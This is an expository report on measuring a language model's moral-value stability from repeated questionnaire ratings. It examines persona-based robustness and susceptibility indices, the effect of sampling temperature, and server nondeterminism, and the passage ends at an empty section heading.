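# Measuring the stability of a language model's values from repeated ratings

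## What it means to measure values by asking again

Researchers often study a large language model's values by giving it a psychological questionnaire written for people. The model can answer the same question differently each time it is asked, so many researchers ask each question several times. Some then treat similar answers as a sign that the model's values are stable. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the repeated answers are evidence of.

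In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) told models to play a hundred characters, each given in a short description such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". Each prompt also gave the model one statement to rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". The model had to give the number first and then its reasoning. The researchers sent each prompt ten times, in separate requests. Suppose nine of the tour guide's replies open with 4 and one opens with 5. The average is 4.1, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far numbers lie from their average, is about 0.32. If all ten replies opened with 4, the standard deviation would be zero, the most stable result this kind of test can show.

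In this report, the persona is the character description, the item is the statement, and a cell is one persona paired with one item. Each number the model returns for a cell is a repeated rating. Costa and colleagues used a hundred personas, thirty items and ten repetitions of each cell, which required 30,000 requests per model.

The items come from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, developed because existing tests covered little beyond empathy and justice. It measures five moral concerns, or "foundations", with six items each: Harm/Care, Fairness/Reciprocity, In-group/Loyalty, Authority/Respect and Purity/Sanctity. For half of the items, people rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone was cruel. For the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement.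 The self-scoring form also includes two unscored items, one of them about being good at math, to catch inattentive respondents. People using that form add up their six ratings for each foundation to get a score from 0 to 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on Harm/Care and 16.5 on Authority/Respect.

### Why ten answers can differ

A language model does not output a rating directly. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) that could come next. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. For the six possible ratings, Costa and colleagues write the probability of digit n as

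p(n) = exp(z_n / T) / [exp(z_0 / T) + … + exp(z_5 / T)]

where z_n is the logit of that digit and T is the temperature, a number that the researcher sets. A low temperature magnifies the gaps between logits. Take a cell in which only 4 and 5 have any real chance and the logit of 4 is higher by 0.2. At a temperature of 1 the model answers 5 about 45% of the time. At 0.1, the setting in the tour guide study, it answers 5 about 12% of the time, with the same logits. Close to zero it practically always gives its most probable answer.

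A commercial service may give different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, attributes this to floating-point rounding, changes in the provider's infrastructure, and unannounced model updates. Lin considers the unannounced updates the greatest threat to reproducibility.

Apart from such accidents, ten repeated ratings are ten draws from one probability distribution, which makes retesting a model less like retesting a person. Someone who fills in a questionnaire again after two weeks has slept, argued with people and forgotten most of the earlier answers, so agreement between the two sittings is evidence that something lasted. Nothing happens to a model between one fresh conversation and the next. Lin therefore uses retesting to describe how random a model's responses to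 a given input are, rather than to test a trait over time. For models whose providers disclose next-token probabilities, Costa and colleagues could calculate the spread of a cell without asking twice.

### Three claims in one word

"Stable" can mean that the same prompt gets the same answer, that a reworded prompt gets an equivalent answer, or that the answers agree with what the model does elsewhere, when it gives advice or makes a choice. The tour guide's ten ratings measure only the first of these, which is repeatability.

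Repeatability and equivalence under rewording are different properties, and researchers measure them differently. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports separate figures for "sampling stability" across runs of one prompt and "perturbation stability" across versions of the prompt that differ in seemingly irrelevant details. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) removes random sampling. It generates several paraphrases of a prompt, takes the model's single most probable response to each, and records the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. Without random sampling, repeatability is perfect by construction, but the model can still contradict itself from one paraphrase to the next.

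Ratings that stay stable when a model is asked again can still fail to match its behaviour. *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey by Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which Ai and colleagues gave twelve models 180 self-descriptive statements and 180 matching practical situations with two options each. The models' self-descriptions and choices matched in only 17% of pairs for extraversion and 60% for openness, compared with over 84% overall for the human participants.

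Suppose the model, playing the tour guide, gives a 4 all ten times. If it holds a stable value of respect for authority in this role, we would also expect it to give a similar rating to "children ought to learn to defer to those in charge", since a response tied to one exact wording would hardly count as a value. We would also expect it, other things being equal, to take the expedition leader's side when a trainee wants to ignore an instruction. Inferring a stable value from repeatable ratings therefore assumes that the ratings would stay similar under rewording and agree with the model's behaviour, and repeating the same question cannot establish either.

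The terms used in the literature vary and can mislead. Dong and colleagues call agreement across repetitions and across wordings "consistency", and reserve "stability" for what survives fine-tuning or a change of temperature. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses "consistency" more narrowly, for the share of five runs at a temperature of 0.2 that gave the most frequent answer to a question. Costa and colleagues use the term "moral robustness". All these terms cover at least some plain repeatability, but a reader who goes by the name alone can easily take it to mean more.

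Repeatability still matters for comparing models. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that real differences between models can't be distinguished from sampling noise unless a model's answers vary less from run to run than answers vary between models. Its survey of eight current models compared the sets of options they selected on 42 questions. Two runs on the same model disagreed on 13% of questions on average, compared with 22% for two different models. Disagreement between runs of the same model ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a single run is weak evidence of how DeepSeek's model differs from other models.

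### Reliability, validity and two habits of answering

Psychologists have older terms for these distinctions. Reliability is whether a measurement repeats. A model's repeatability corresponds to test-retest reliability in people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that when people took the BFI-2, a personality questionnaire, twice, their two sets of scores correlated at between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the trait. Equivalence under rewording corresponds to parallel-forms reliability.

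A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Answers can be consistent without being valid, which is easy to see on an exam because it has right answers. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave each model the same project management questions five times and found that accuracy barely varied between runs, with standard deviations below 0.6 percentage points. The study warns that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. A moral questionnaire has no answer key, so repeated ratings would not reveal a consistent error.

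As Lin puts it, an unreliable instrument cannot be valid, so a wide spread in repeated ratings is a real objection to inferring a value from a rating. A narrow spread removes only that objection. Others remain, including problems with the questionnaire itself that asking a model more often cannot fix. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, reviews complaints about the MFQ in human samples: items meant to measure the same foundation correlate weakly with each other, the five-foundation structure fits the data badly, and response patterns differ too much between populations to be compared.

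Two habits of answering can also produce consistent ratings that don't reflect any value. One is scale use, the tendency to choose from the same part of the scale regardless of an item's content. In Costa and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 Nano with no persona averaged between 3.1 and 4.0 on all five foundations, while the larger GPT-4.1 ranged from 1.0 on Purity/Sanctity to 4.6 on Fairness/Reciprocity. The smaller model may give the five foundations similar weight, or it may tend to choose 3s and 4s for any item.

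Response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to favour one labelled option, regardless of content. Lin cites models that endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", as a respondent who agrees with everything would. The MFQ is poorly suited to detecting this because it has no reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. A model with a fixed habit of answering 4 would give the tour guide's statement a 4 all ten times, and would give the same rating to the items on chastity, cruelty and the history of its country.

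### The first statistics, 2022 to 2024

The practice of checking a model's answers by repetition came from personality testing. The early results concern models such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and are only of historical interest for current systems. The choice of statistic still matters, because each one compares something different and they still give conflicting results.

Most of the early studies used the standard deviation of repeated scores. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) ran a personality test and a political test a hundred times for each of several assigned roles to measure this variability. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), Huang, Jiao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and varied the prompt instead. They combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of answer label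 and two answer orders into 2,500 versions of a test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Their standard deviation therefore mostly measures whether reworded versions of the test give equivalent scores. For GPT-3.5 it was 0.3 or 0.4 on each trait, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in a large human sample, and they concluded that the model was reliable.

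That comparison doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was twice as steady as people, because the human figure measures how much people differ from one another, while the model's figure measures how much one model differs from itself. A fairer comparison is with how much one person's score changes between sittings. If people differ with a standard deviation of 0.7 and their scores correlate at 0.85 on retest, the variation between sittings has a standard deviation of roughly 0.27 (0.7 times the square root of 0.15). By that rough estimate, GPT-3.5 was about as steady as a person retaking the same test, which is respectable given that the language of its test kept changing.

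Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, objected to standard deviations for a different reason, which is that there is no accepted cut-off for how small they should be. They instead used two coefficients with published cut-offs. They gave seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six in June 2024.

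Weighted kappa compares each answer from the first sitting with the answer to the same item in the second. It measures how much better they agree than chance would predict, given how often each rating occurs, and it counts a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Llama 3 and GPT-4o did well, but GPT-4 had a negative kappa on seven of the 21 scales.

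The intraclass correlation compares the variation between the things being measured with the variation between repeated measurements of the same thing. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), for example, a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the total variance was between survey responses, and the rest was between repeated forecasts for the same response. In the personality study, the things being measured were the items of a scale. Llama 3 reached at least fair agreement, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, on 17 of 21 scales, and Gemini did so on five.

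When a model answers every item alike, the standard deviation can indicate perfect stability while these coefficients are low or undefined. GPT-3 gave the same rating to every item on public self-consciousness in both sittings, so the standard deviation of its repeated answers would be zero. The intraclass correlation depends on differences between items, and Bodroža and colleagues could report no value for GPT-3. Four other models had a correlation of zero on that scale, as one would expect if all their answers in at least one sitting were identical, and the study counts the scale among those with the least agreement. Neither statistic shows whether a model has anything like the trait. Costa and colleagues' robustness index for moral ratings is one divided by the average standard deviation within a cell, so a model that answered 3 to everything would score infinity.

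## The robustness and susceptibility indices, and what they found

The benchmark by Costa and colleagues measures susceptibility as well as robustness. The susceptibility index measures how much a model's ratings change when it plays a different character, so a model that answered 3 to everything would score zero. The study was first posted in November 2025, and a May 2026 revision uses simpler formulas and a somewhat different set of models. The revision compares fifteen models from six families: two each from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama 4, and five from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation.

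### Computing the two indices

The hundred personas come from a large collection of synthetic character descriptions. Most are defined by a job or a hobby, such as a materials scientist, a fan of the Real Salt Lake soccer team, or an iOS developer who "loathes excessive typecasting". A few have an obvious connection to morality, such as "a deeply religious family member". Costa and colleagues sent each item in a separate request, because earlier items may influence later answers when the whole questionnaire is in one prompt. The hundred personas and thirty items make 3,000 persona-item cells for each model.

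For each cell, the researchers compute the mean of the ten ratings, m, and their standard deviation, s:

s = √{[(y₁ − m)² + … + (y₁₀ − m)²] / 9}

where y₁ to y₁₀ are the ratings. They divide by 9 instead of 10 because ratings lie closer to their own mean than to the model's long-run mean, which would otherwise make the variance look too small. The average of s over all cells is the mean within-cell spread, and the robustness index is its reciprocal:

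R = 1 / (average of s over the 3,000 cells)

Susceptibility starts from the cell means. For one item, each of the hundred personas has a mean rating, and t is the standard deviation of those hundred means. Then

S = average of t over the 30 items

If half the personas averaged 2 on an item and the other half averaged 4, its t would be about 1. Differences of that size occur. Averaged over the models, a persona who "firmly believes Christmas should be celebrated only in December" scored 4.58 on Authority/Respect, while a skeptical statistician scored 1.64.

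In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study with the same two indices, Costa and Vicente (2026) estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, resampling their own data to see how much the result changes. They draw a hundred personas at random from the original hundred, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the index. The standard deviation across 2,000 such draws is the standard error due to the choice of personas. They also resample the ten repetitions within each cell 400 times, and combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They do not resample the thirty items, so the error bars indicate how much a score might change with other personas of the same kind, but not with other moral questions.

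### Results for fifteen models

The first two numeric columns give the values and standard errors that Costa and colleagues report. The last column, calculated from R, gives the share of cells that would contain a slip if every slip consisted of one reply in ten being off by one point.

| Model | R | S | Cells with one slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.70 ± 15.08 | 0.751 ± 0.030 | 3% |
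| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.04 ± 10.72 | 0.747 ± 0.028 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.73 ± 2.10 | 0.809 ± 0.032 | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.48 ± 0.83 | 0.821 ± 0.037 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.86 ± 0.73 | 0.663 ± 0.039 | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.28 ± 0.77 | 0.723 ± 0.047 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.31 ± 0.46 | 0.827 ± 0.037 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.96 ± 0.56 | 1.043 ± 0.044 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 9.75 ± 0.42 | 0.793 ± 0.031 | 32% |
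| Llama 4 Scout | 4.59 ± 0.16 | 0.667 ± 0.028 | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.37 ± 0.14 | 0.706 ± 0.022 | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.08 ± 0.16 | 0.794 ± 0.034 | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.33 ± 0.11 | 0.915 ± 0.039 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 3.31 ± 0.09 | 0.773 ± 0.029 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.27 ± 0.07 | 0.698 ± 0.034 | 97% |

The highest R in the table is 33 times the lowest, while the highest S is about 1.6 times the lowest. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across models divided by their mean) is 152% for R and 13% for S.

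Models from the same family tend to have similar values of R. Family accounts for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of R, whereas sorting the fifteen models at random into six groups of the same sizes would account for 36% on average. If we leave out the two Claude models and recompute from the published values, family still accounts for about 89%. Google's two models are the main exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has an R nearly three times that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, and this pair accounts for about four fifths of the variation within families.

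Size has no consistent relationship with R. GPT-4.1 scores higher than its two smaller versions, but GPT-4o scores lower than GPT-4o Mini. For S, Costa and colleagues report no pattern by model family, but a mild tendency for larger models within a family to score higher. The difference is clearest between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite and between GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. In both pairs, it is more than twice its standard error, if we treat the two models' errors as independent. Claude Sonnet and Haiku have nearly the same S, as do GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini.

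Across models, R and S are almost unrelated. The study reports a correlation of −0.03, which matches the value calculated with the logarithm of R; using R itself gives about −0.11. On Purity/Sanctity alone, the correlation is −0.49, so the more repeatable models tended to change their ratings less between personas. With so few models and five foundations tested, this correlation (p = 0.07) could easily be due to chance.

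An earlier version of the study found a positive correlation between the two indices, 0.27 overall and 0.41 without the Grok models. TELUS Digital (2026), the company whose research hub funded the work, publicised this in a February press release as a "robustness paradox". The company said that models that were better at staying in character also changed their moral judgements more when the character changed. It described this as a hidden risk for businesses and recommended its own testing product.

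The current results do not support the paradox. The earlier version rescaled both indices to lie between 0 and 1, but rescaling the current values the same way still gives a correlation near zero, so the difference must come from the models or their ratings. The revision added two Llama 4 models and removed three GPT-5 models, including GPT-5 Nano, which ranked last on both robustness and susceptibility in the earlier results section. A single model at the bottom of both rankings can raise a weak correlation. The release also announced that larger models are more susceptible than smaller ones from the same family, but the revised study reports only the mild tendency described above.

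### Turning R back into answers

Neither an R of 107.7 nor an R of 3.27 has an obvious meaning, though the first looks far better. Working out what answers would produce these values helps to interpret them.

The tour guide's cell, with nine ratings of 4 and one of 5, has a standard deviation of 0.316. Assume that every cell with any variation has this same pattern, in which one of the ten replies slips by one point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a mean within-cell spread of 1/107.7, or about 0.0093. Dividing this by 0.316 gives 0.029, so about 3% of its cells would contain a slip, which is 88 slips in 30,000 replies. DeepSeek V3 has a mean spread of about 0.306, so about 97% of its cells would contain one, or roughly 2,900 slips. These slip counts are calculated from the published averages, and the study did not count slips.

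So even the least robust model in the benchmark could be giving its usual rating more than nine times out of ten. Its ratings also vary much less between repetitions than between personas, with a mean within-cell spread of 0.31 compared with an S of 0.70. Under the same assumption about slips, the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of total variance that lies between personas, is roughly 83% for DeepSeek V3 and 99.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both figures would normally count as good, although one model's R is 33 times the other's.

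Other patterns of answers would give the same R. DeepSeek V3 would also score 3.27 if it split its replies evenly between two neighbouring ratings in 58% of cells, or between 0 and 5 in about 12% of cells, and gave the same rating every time in the rest. In the second case the model would reverse its moral judgement from one request to the next, which is much more serious than wavering between "moderately agree" and "strongly agree". To distinguish these cases, researchers have to report how far apart the ratings within a cell are, as Costa and Vicente do for their fine-tuned models.

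### What the reciprocal does

Because R is a reciprocal, the same difference in slips changes R far more at the top of the table than at the bottom. If each affected cell contains one slip, DeepSeek V3.1 makes about 580 fewer slips than DeepSeek V3 and its R is 0.8 higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes about 15 fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5 and its R is 15.7 higher.

The reciprocal also affects the comparison between R and S. The coefficient of variation is 152% for R but about 75% for the mean within-cell spread. Models still differ much more in repeatability than in susceptibility, but about half of the headline contrast comes from taking the reciprocal.

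The standard error of R also grows with R, because it is approximately the standard error of the mean spread multiplied by R². The published figures imply a standard error on the mean spread of about 0.0013 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.0065 for DeepSeek V3, so the benchmark measured Claude's spread more precisely in absolute terms. Yet the standard error of R is 15.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for DeepSeek V3. The R values of the two Claude models differ by less than the standard error of their difference (about 18.5 if the errors are independent), so the data do not establish which of the two is more repeatable.

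The effect is most visible when Costa and colleagues compute R for each moral foundation separately, because each foundation has only 600 cells. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an R of 268.9 on Fairness/Reciprocity, with a standard error of 126.5. That R reflects about seven slips in 6,000 replies, and an eighth slip would lower it by more than 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 79.8 on the same foundation. On Harm/Care the order reverses, with 175.2 for Sonnet and 83.6 for Haiku. Each difference amounts to fewer than twenty replies, which is too few to conclude that one model is firmer about fairness and the other about harm.

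We also can't get a model's overall R by averaging its R over the five foundations. Those averages are nearly equal, at 118.1 for Haiku and 118.9 for Sonnet, but the overall values are 92.0 and 107.7. Costa and Vicente avoid this by using the mean within-cell spread when they compare foundations, because the overall spread is the average of the five foundation-level spreads.

For less repeatable models, the foundation-level values are more informative. DeepSeek V3 has an R of 6.1 on Harm/Care and 2.2 on Purity/Sanctity, with standard errors below 0.5. Fourteen of the fifteen models are more repeatable on Harm/Care than on Purity/Sanctity, and the personas differ less on Harm/Care in all fifteen. Models may have firmer views about harm than about purity. However, their Harm/Care ratings also average 4.1 out of 5 without a persona, and ratings that close to the top of the scale have less room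 to vary.

Ten repetitions can also make a very repeatable model look more repeatable than it is. If a model has a 0.3% chance of giving a neighbouring rating in every cell, the true standard deviation of each cell is about 0.055 and the true R is about 18. In ten draws, a slip would turn up in only about 3% of cells. The other 97% would have a measured spread of zero, so the estimated R would be about 106. Dividing by 9 instead of 10 does not help, because it corrects the average variance and not the average standard deviation.

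How much this matters for Claude depends on where its slips occur. If they come from a few cells where the model's probability is split between two ratings, ten repetitions give a roughly correct R. If they are scattered thinly over thousands of cells, Claude's R under the study's own definition could be several times lower than 108. Next-token probabilities, which Costa and colleagues used for OpenAI's five models, would show which is the case. Sampling each Claude cell a few hundred times would too, but would cost more.

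### Does post-training explain robustness?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and behave in certain ways, often using human ratings of its answers. Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness depends mainly on post-training and susceptibility mainly on pre-training.

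The researchers found that R, the robustness index, differs sharply between model families and shows no consistent relationship with size. If larger models were better at keeping their answers steady, R should rise with size within each family. Since it doesn't, the researchers look for a cause that models from one developer share but that differs between developers, and post-training is a plausible candidate.

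Models from one developer share a great deal else. They may have the same pre-training data, tokenizer and serving software, and similar architectures. R depends directly on the probabilities of six digits at a temperature of 0.1, and any of these shared features could affect those probabilities or how the service samples from them. Ruling out size as the explanation leaves all of these possible. There are also only six families, so any claim about why families differ rests on six data points, however many requests the researchers sent.

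A direct test would measure R in one model before and after post-training, with the same serving software and temperature. The benchmark includes no model that has only been pre-trained. Such a model may not follow the instruction to begin with a number, but researchers could read the probabilities of the six digits directly. The two Gemini models also complicate the argument, because one is almost three times as robust as the other although they belong to the same generation. If post-training is the main influence on R, then either Google trained the two quite differently or something else caused the difference.

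The argument for susceptibility is weaker. Costa and colleagues reason that pre-training on similar text would explain why S varies little between models, does not depend on family and depends only slightly on size. But every model also played the same hundred personas and rated the same thirty items. If most descriptions are about a job or a hobby, even a competent model could infer little about the person's morals, and S would be similar whatever the training. Similar post-training could explain the similarity just as well, because developers all train their models to follow instructions, including instructions to play a role. Testing a second set of personas with stronger or weaker moral content would help. If S changed a great deal with the personas but stayed similar across models, its narrow range would reflect the personas more than pre-training.

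In the follow-up study, Costa and Vicente found that further training lowered R, even when the examples were harmless, and that training on harmful examples also raised S. Training after the first stage can therefore change robustness, as the original argument requires, but it can also change susceptibility.

Costa and colleagues add a more specific conjecture about why the Claude models scored so high. Anthropic trains them with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises its own answers against a written set of principles. The researchers suggest this gives the model practice in working out how people with different values would respond to a moral question. Claude would then have a more accurate idea of each persona's morals, and so would give steady answers. They point out that Claude's S is not the lowest in the benchmark, so the model is not simply ignoring the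 personas.

That observation is correct. Claude's two values of S are the sixth and seventh lowest of the fifteen, close to the average of 0.78, and they rule out that Claude has a high R because it gives every persona the same answers. They don't show that its answers are accurate. A model that chose one rating for each persona from a crude stereotype, and gave that rating nearly every time, would have the same high R and middling S. Researchers would need two things to separate these explanations. The first is data on how people who fit the descriptions answer the questionnaire, but the benchmark has no human answers for the hundred personas. The second is a set of models whose training differs only in Constitutional AI, but the only two models the conjecture is meant to explain come from the same company.

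## How temperature and answer extraction set the spread

Apart from any effect of training, the robustness index R depends on the temperature researchers choose and how they turn the model's output into a number. Either choice can change R severalfold while the model's preferences among the ratings stay the same.

### From logits to the standard deviation

Take a cell in which only two neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 5, have any real chance, and let g be the gap between their logits. At temperature T, the less likely rating has probability

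q = 1 / [1 + exp(g / T)]

Because the two ratings are one point apart, their standard deviation (SD) over many draws is √[q(1 − q)]. Substituting for q and taking the reciprocal, as R does, gives

1/SD = exp(g / 2T) + exp(−g / 2T)

When T is small compared with g, the first term is much larger than the second, and doubling the gap roughly squares the result. When T is large, both terms are close to 1 and the gap has little effect on it.

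| Temperature | 1/SD for g = 0.5 | 1/SD for g = 1.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.3 | 148 | 12.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.06 | 2.26 | 1.09 |

At a temperature of 1, the model with the smaller gap gives its second choice 38% of the time and the model with the larger gap does so 27% of the time, a modest difference in firmness. At 0.1, the figures are 0.7% and 0.005%, and the model with the larger gap appears twelve times as robust as the other. As T approaches zero, 1/SD grows without limit for any gap above zero. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that R would then be infinite, and conclude that a fair comparison needs the same temperature for every model. It does, but the size of the difference between models still depends on which temperature is used.

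A low temperature can hide how a model spreads probability across ratings. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate metaphors for qualities such as familiarity. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned a probability of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to 3 and 0.037 to 1. Ratings drawn from these probabilities at a temperature of 1 would have a 1/SD of about 2.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the 1/SD would be roughly 950, and ten repeated ratings would almost certainly all be 2.

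The same arithmetic can be run backwards to estimate the gap between two neighbouring ratings from a model's R on the moral benchmark. If the gap were the same in all of a model's cells, it would be about 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an R of 107.7, and about 0.21 for DeepSeek V3, which has an R of 3.27. At a temperature of 1, those gaps would give R values of 2.2 and 2.0, so the 33-fold difference between the models would shrink to about 10%.

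Gaps vary across real cells, and at a low temperature the few nearly tied cells contribute most of the average spread. Which of two models has the larger average spread can therefore depend on temperature. Suppose model A has a gap of 0.8 in every cell, while model B has a gap of 3 in nine out of ten cells and 0.1 in the tenth.

| Temperature | R of model A | R of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 23 |
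| 0.3 | 4.1 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Model B has a clear preference on 90% of the questions and no clear preference on the rest, while model A has a mild preference on all of them. Which model is more robust depends on how we define robustness. In this example, the temperature determines which model ranks higher, even though no one has chosen a definition.

### The temperature sweep

In the current version of the benchmark study, Costa and colleagues analyze temperature for the five OpenAI models, using the log-probabilities of the twenty most likely first tokens in each cell. A log-probability differs from the logit only by a constant that cancels out in the formula for the ratings, so one set of log-probabilities is enough to calculate a cell's mean and standard deviation at any temperature, with no sampling error.

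When one of the six digits was missing from the top twenty, the researchers gave it the lowest log-probability on the list, which is the highest it could have had. As a check, they gave missing digits zero probability instead, and the curves for R and S barely changed for any of the five models. They also compared the calculation with direct sampling, using 50 samples at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2.

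The published curves for these five models do not cross between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.3, so within that range temperature changes how far apart the models are but not their order. The benchmark uses a temperature of 0.1, which is outside that range. The order could be different there, as it is for models A and B above, which keep one order from 0.3 upwards but have the opposite order at 0.1. There are no curves for the ten models from other companies, although the largest differences in the benchmark are between companies.

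Temperature also affects the susceptibility index, S. At a very high temperature, all six digits become equally likely, every persona's mean approaches 2.5, and S approaches zero. Differences between personas can also shrink at ordinary settings. For example, if one persona prefers 4 to 3 and another prefers 3 to 4, their means are almost a full point apart at a low temperature and closer together at a higher one. An earlier version of the study stated that a higher temperature increases the differences between personas as well as the spread within a cell, but that cannot hold at every temperature.

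### Reasoning before the number

Sampling explains the benchmark's low R values less easily than its high ones, because at a temperature of 0.1 a model splits its replies evenly only when two ratings are nearly tied. If the draw of the first digit were the only source of variation, DeepSeek V3 and the two Grok models would need either very many near-ties or fewer near-ties between distant ratings. If they had neither, something else must have varied between requests.

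One possible source of the spread is the reasoning that many current models write, often hidden from the user, before the visible reply. An instruction to start with the number applies only to the visible reply, so it does not prevent this reasoning. The variance of the rating then combines the variation in the digit after a given piece of reasoning with the variation between the ratings that different pieces of reasoning lead to. A low temperature on the final digit reduces only the first part. If the reasoning favours a 4 in 70% of runs and a 3 in the other 30%, the standard deviation is 0.46 and 1/SD is 2.2, even if the model always gives the digit its reasoning favours.

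A temperature of 0.1 also makes the reasoning less variable, provided the service applies it there. But a chain of reasoning takes hundreds of random draws, while a bare rating takes one. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from the usual text, 39% of 500-token chains would depart from it somewhere. Many of these departures would change only the wording, but some would change the rating.

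Reasoning also makes the logit method fail unless researchers adapt it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open models assign to each whole number when asked for a random one. In its default mode, the small model Qwen3-0.6B put a probability of 0.99965 on the token that opens a block of reasoning. That left almost no probability for a digit in the first position, so Ansari had to switch reasoning off to take the measurement.

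Costa and colleagues do not report which of their fifteen models reasoned before giving a number, so differences in R that appear to come from model family could come from reasoning instead. If Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did not, that difference alone could account for the nearly threefold gap in R between them. Some services for reasoning models also refuse to accept a temperature setting. The model then runs at the provider's setting, and its R values are not comparable with values measured at a temperature of 0.1.

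### Servers and interfaces

Lin attributes differing replies at a temperature of zero partly to floating-point rounding. This explanation is correct but incomplete, and more recent work has traced how rounding leads to different answers.

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the software chooses the order of addition according to the shape of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different log-probabilities when processed alone than when processed in a batch. If the top two tokens are close enough in probability, this difference changes which one ranks first, and therefore changes the reply.

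*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this account to He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. They argue that the computation is often repeatable for a fixed batch, and that users see variation because they don't control which batch their request joins. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs, even at a temperature of zero.

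How much a rating varies between runs may depend on its token probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities changed between runs when they mixed a prompt with others in batches of 2 to 16, using four open models and several types of processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The variation was similar in size across all four models. The researchers infer that when one model's output varies more than another's, it is probably because the model has more intermediate probabilities or gives longer answers.

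Server variation therefore mostly affects the near-tied cells that contribute most to the spread. A low temperature makes those cells more sensitive, because the formula divides any error in the logits by T. Suppose rounding changes the gap between two ratings' logits from 0.10 to 0.15. The less likely rating's share of replies falls from 47.5% to 46.3% at a temperature of 1, and from 27% to 18% at 0.1.

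Ansari found a similar pattern when running the same models on two machines with different processors and number formats. The machines agreed on the most likely number in 93.2% of conditions at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 97.8% at 0.8. At 0.1, the typical difference between the machines' probabilities rounded to 0.0000, but in the tenth of conditions where they differed most, it was at least 0.16, about three times as large as at a temperature of 1. So a low temperature hides small numerical differences in most conditions and magnifies them in a few. Ansari deliberately used different machines, and variation within one company's service may well be smaller.

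Researchers can also access the same model in different ways. Mangiaterra and colleagues collected ratings from GPT-4o Mini in two sessions through the ChatGPT website and two through the API, the interface that programs use. Ratings from the two website sessions correlated at 0.66 to 0.91, depending on the quality and language rated, while those from the two API sessions correlated at 0.98 to 0.99.

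The gap is large for a single model, but the interface was not the only difference. Through the API, the researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by their probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating for "Evolution is a lottery", for example, was 2.158, a figure no single reply could contain. The website gave one rating per answer, at a temperature the researchers could not set. Much of the API's higher reliability may come from replacing a random draw with an average over the probabilities, which removes sampling error by construction.

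The more repeatable method sometimes agreed less with human ratings. For the imageability of English metaphors (how easily they call up a mental picture), the website ratings had a retest correlation of 0.66 and a correlation with human ratings of 0.56. The corresponding figures for the API ratings were 0.98 and 0.42. For the familiarity of Italian metaphors, the API ratings agreed better with human ratings (0.42, against 0.20 for the website).

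### Post-training narrows the choice

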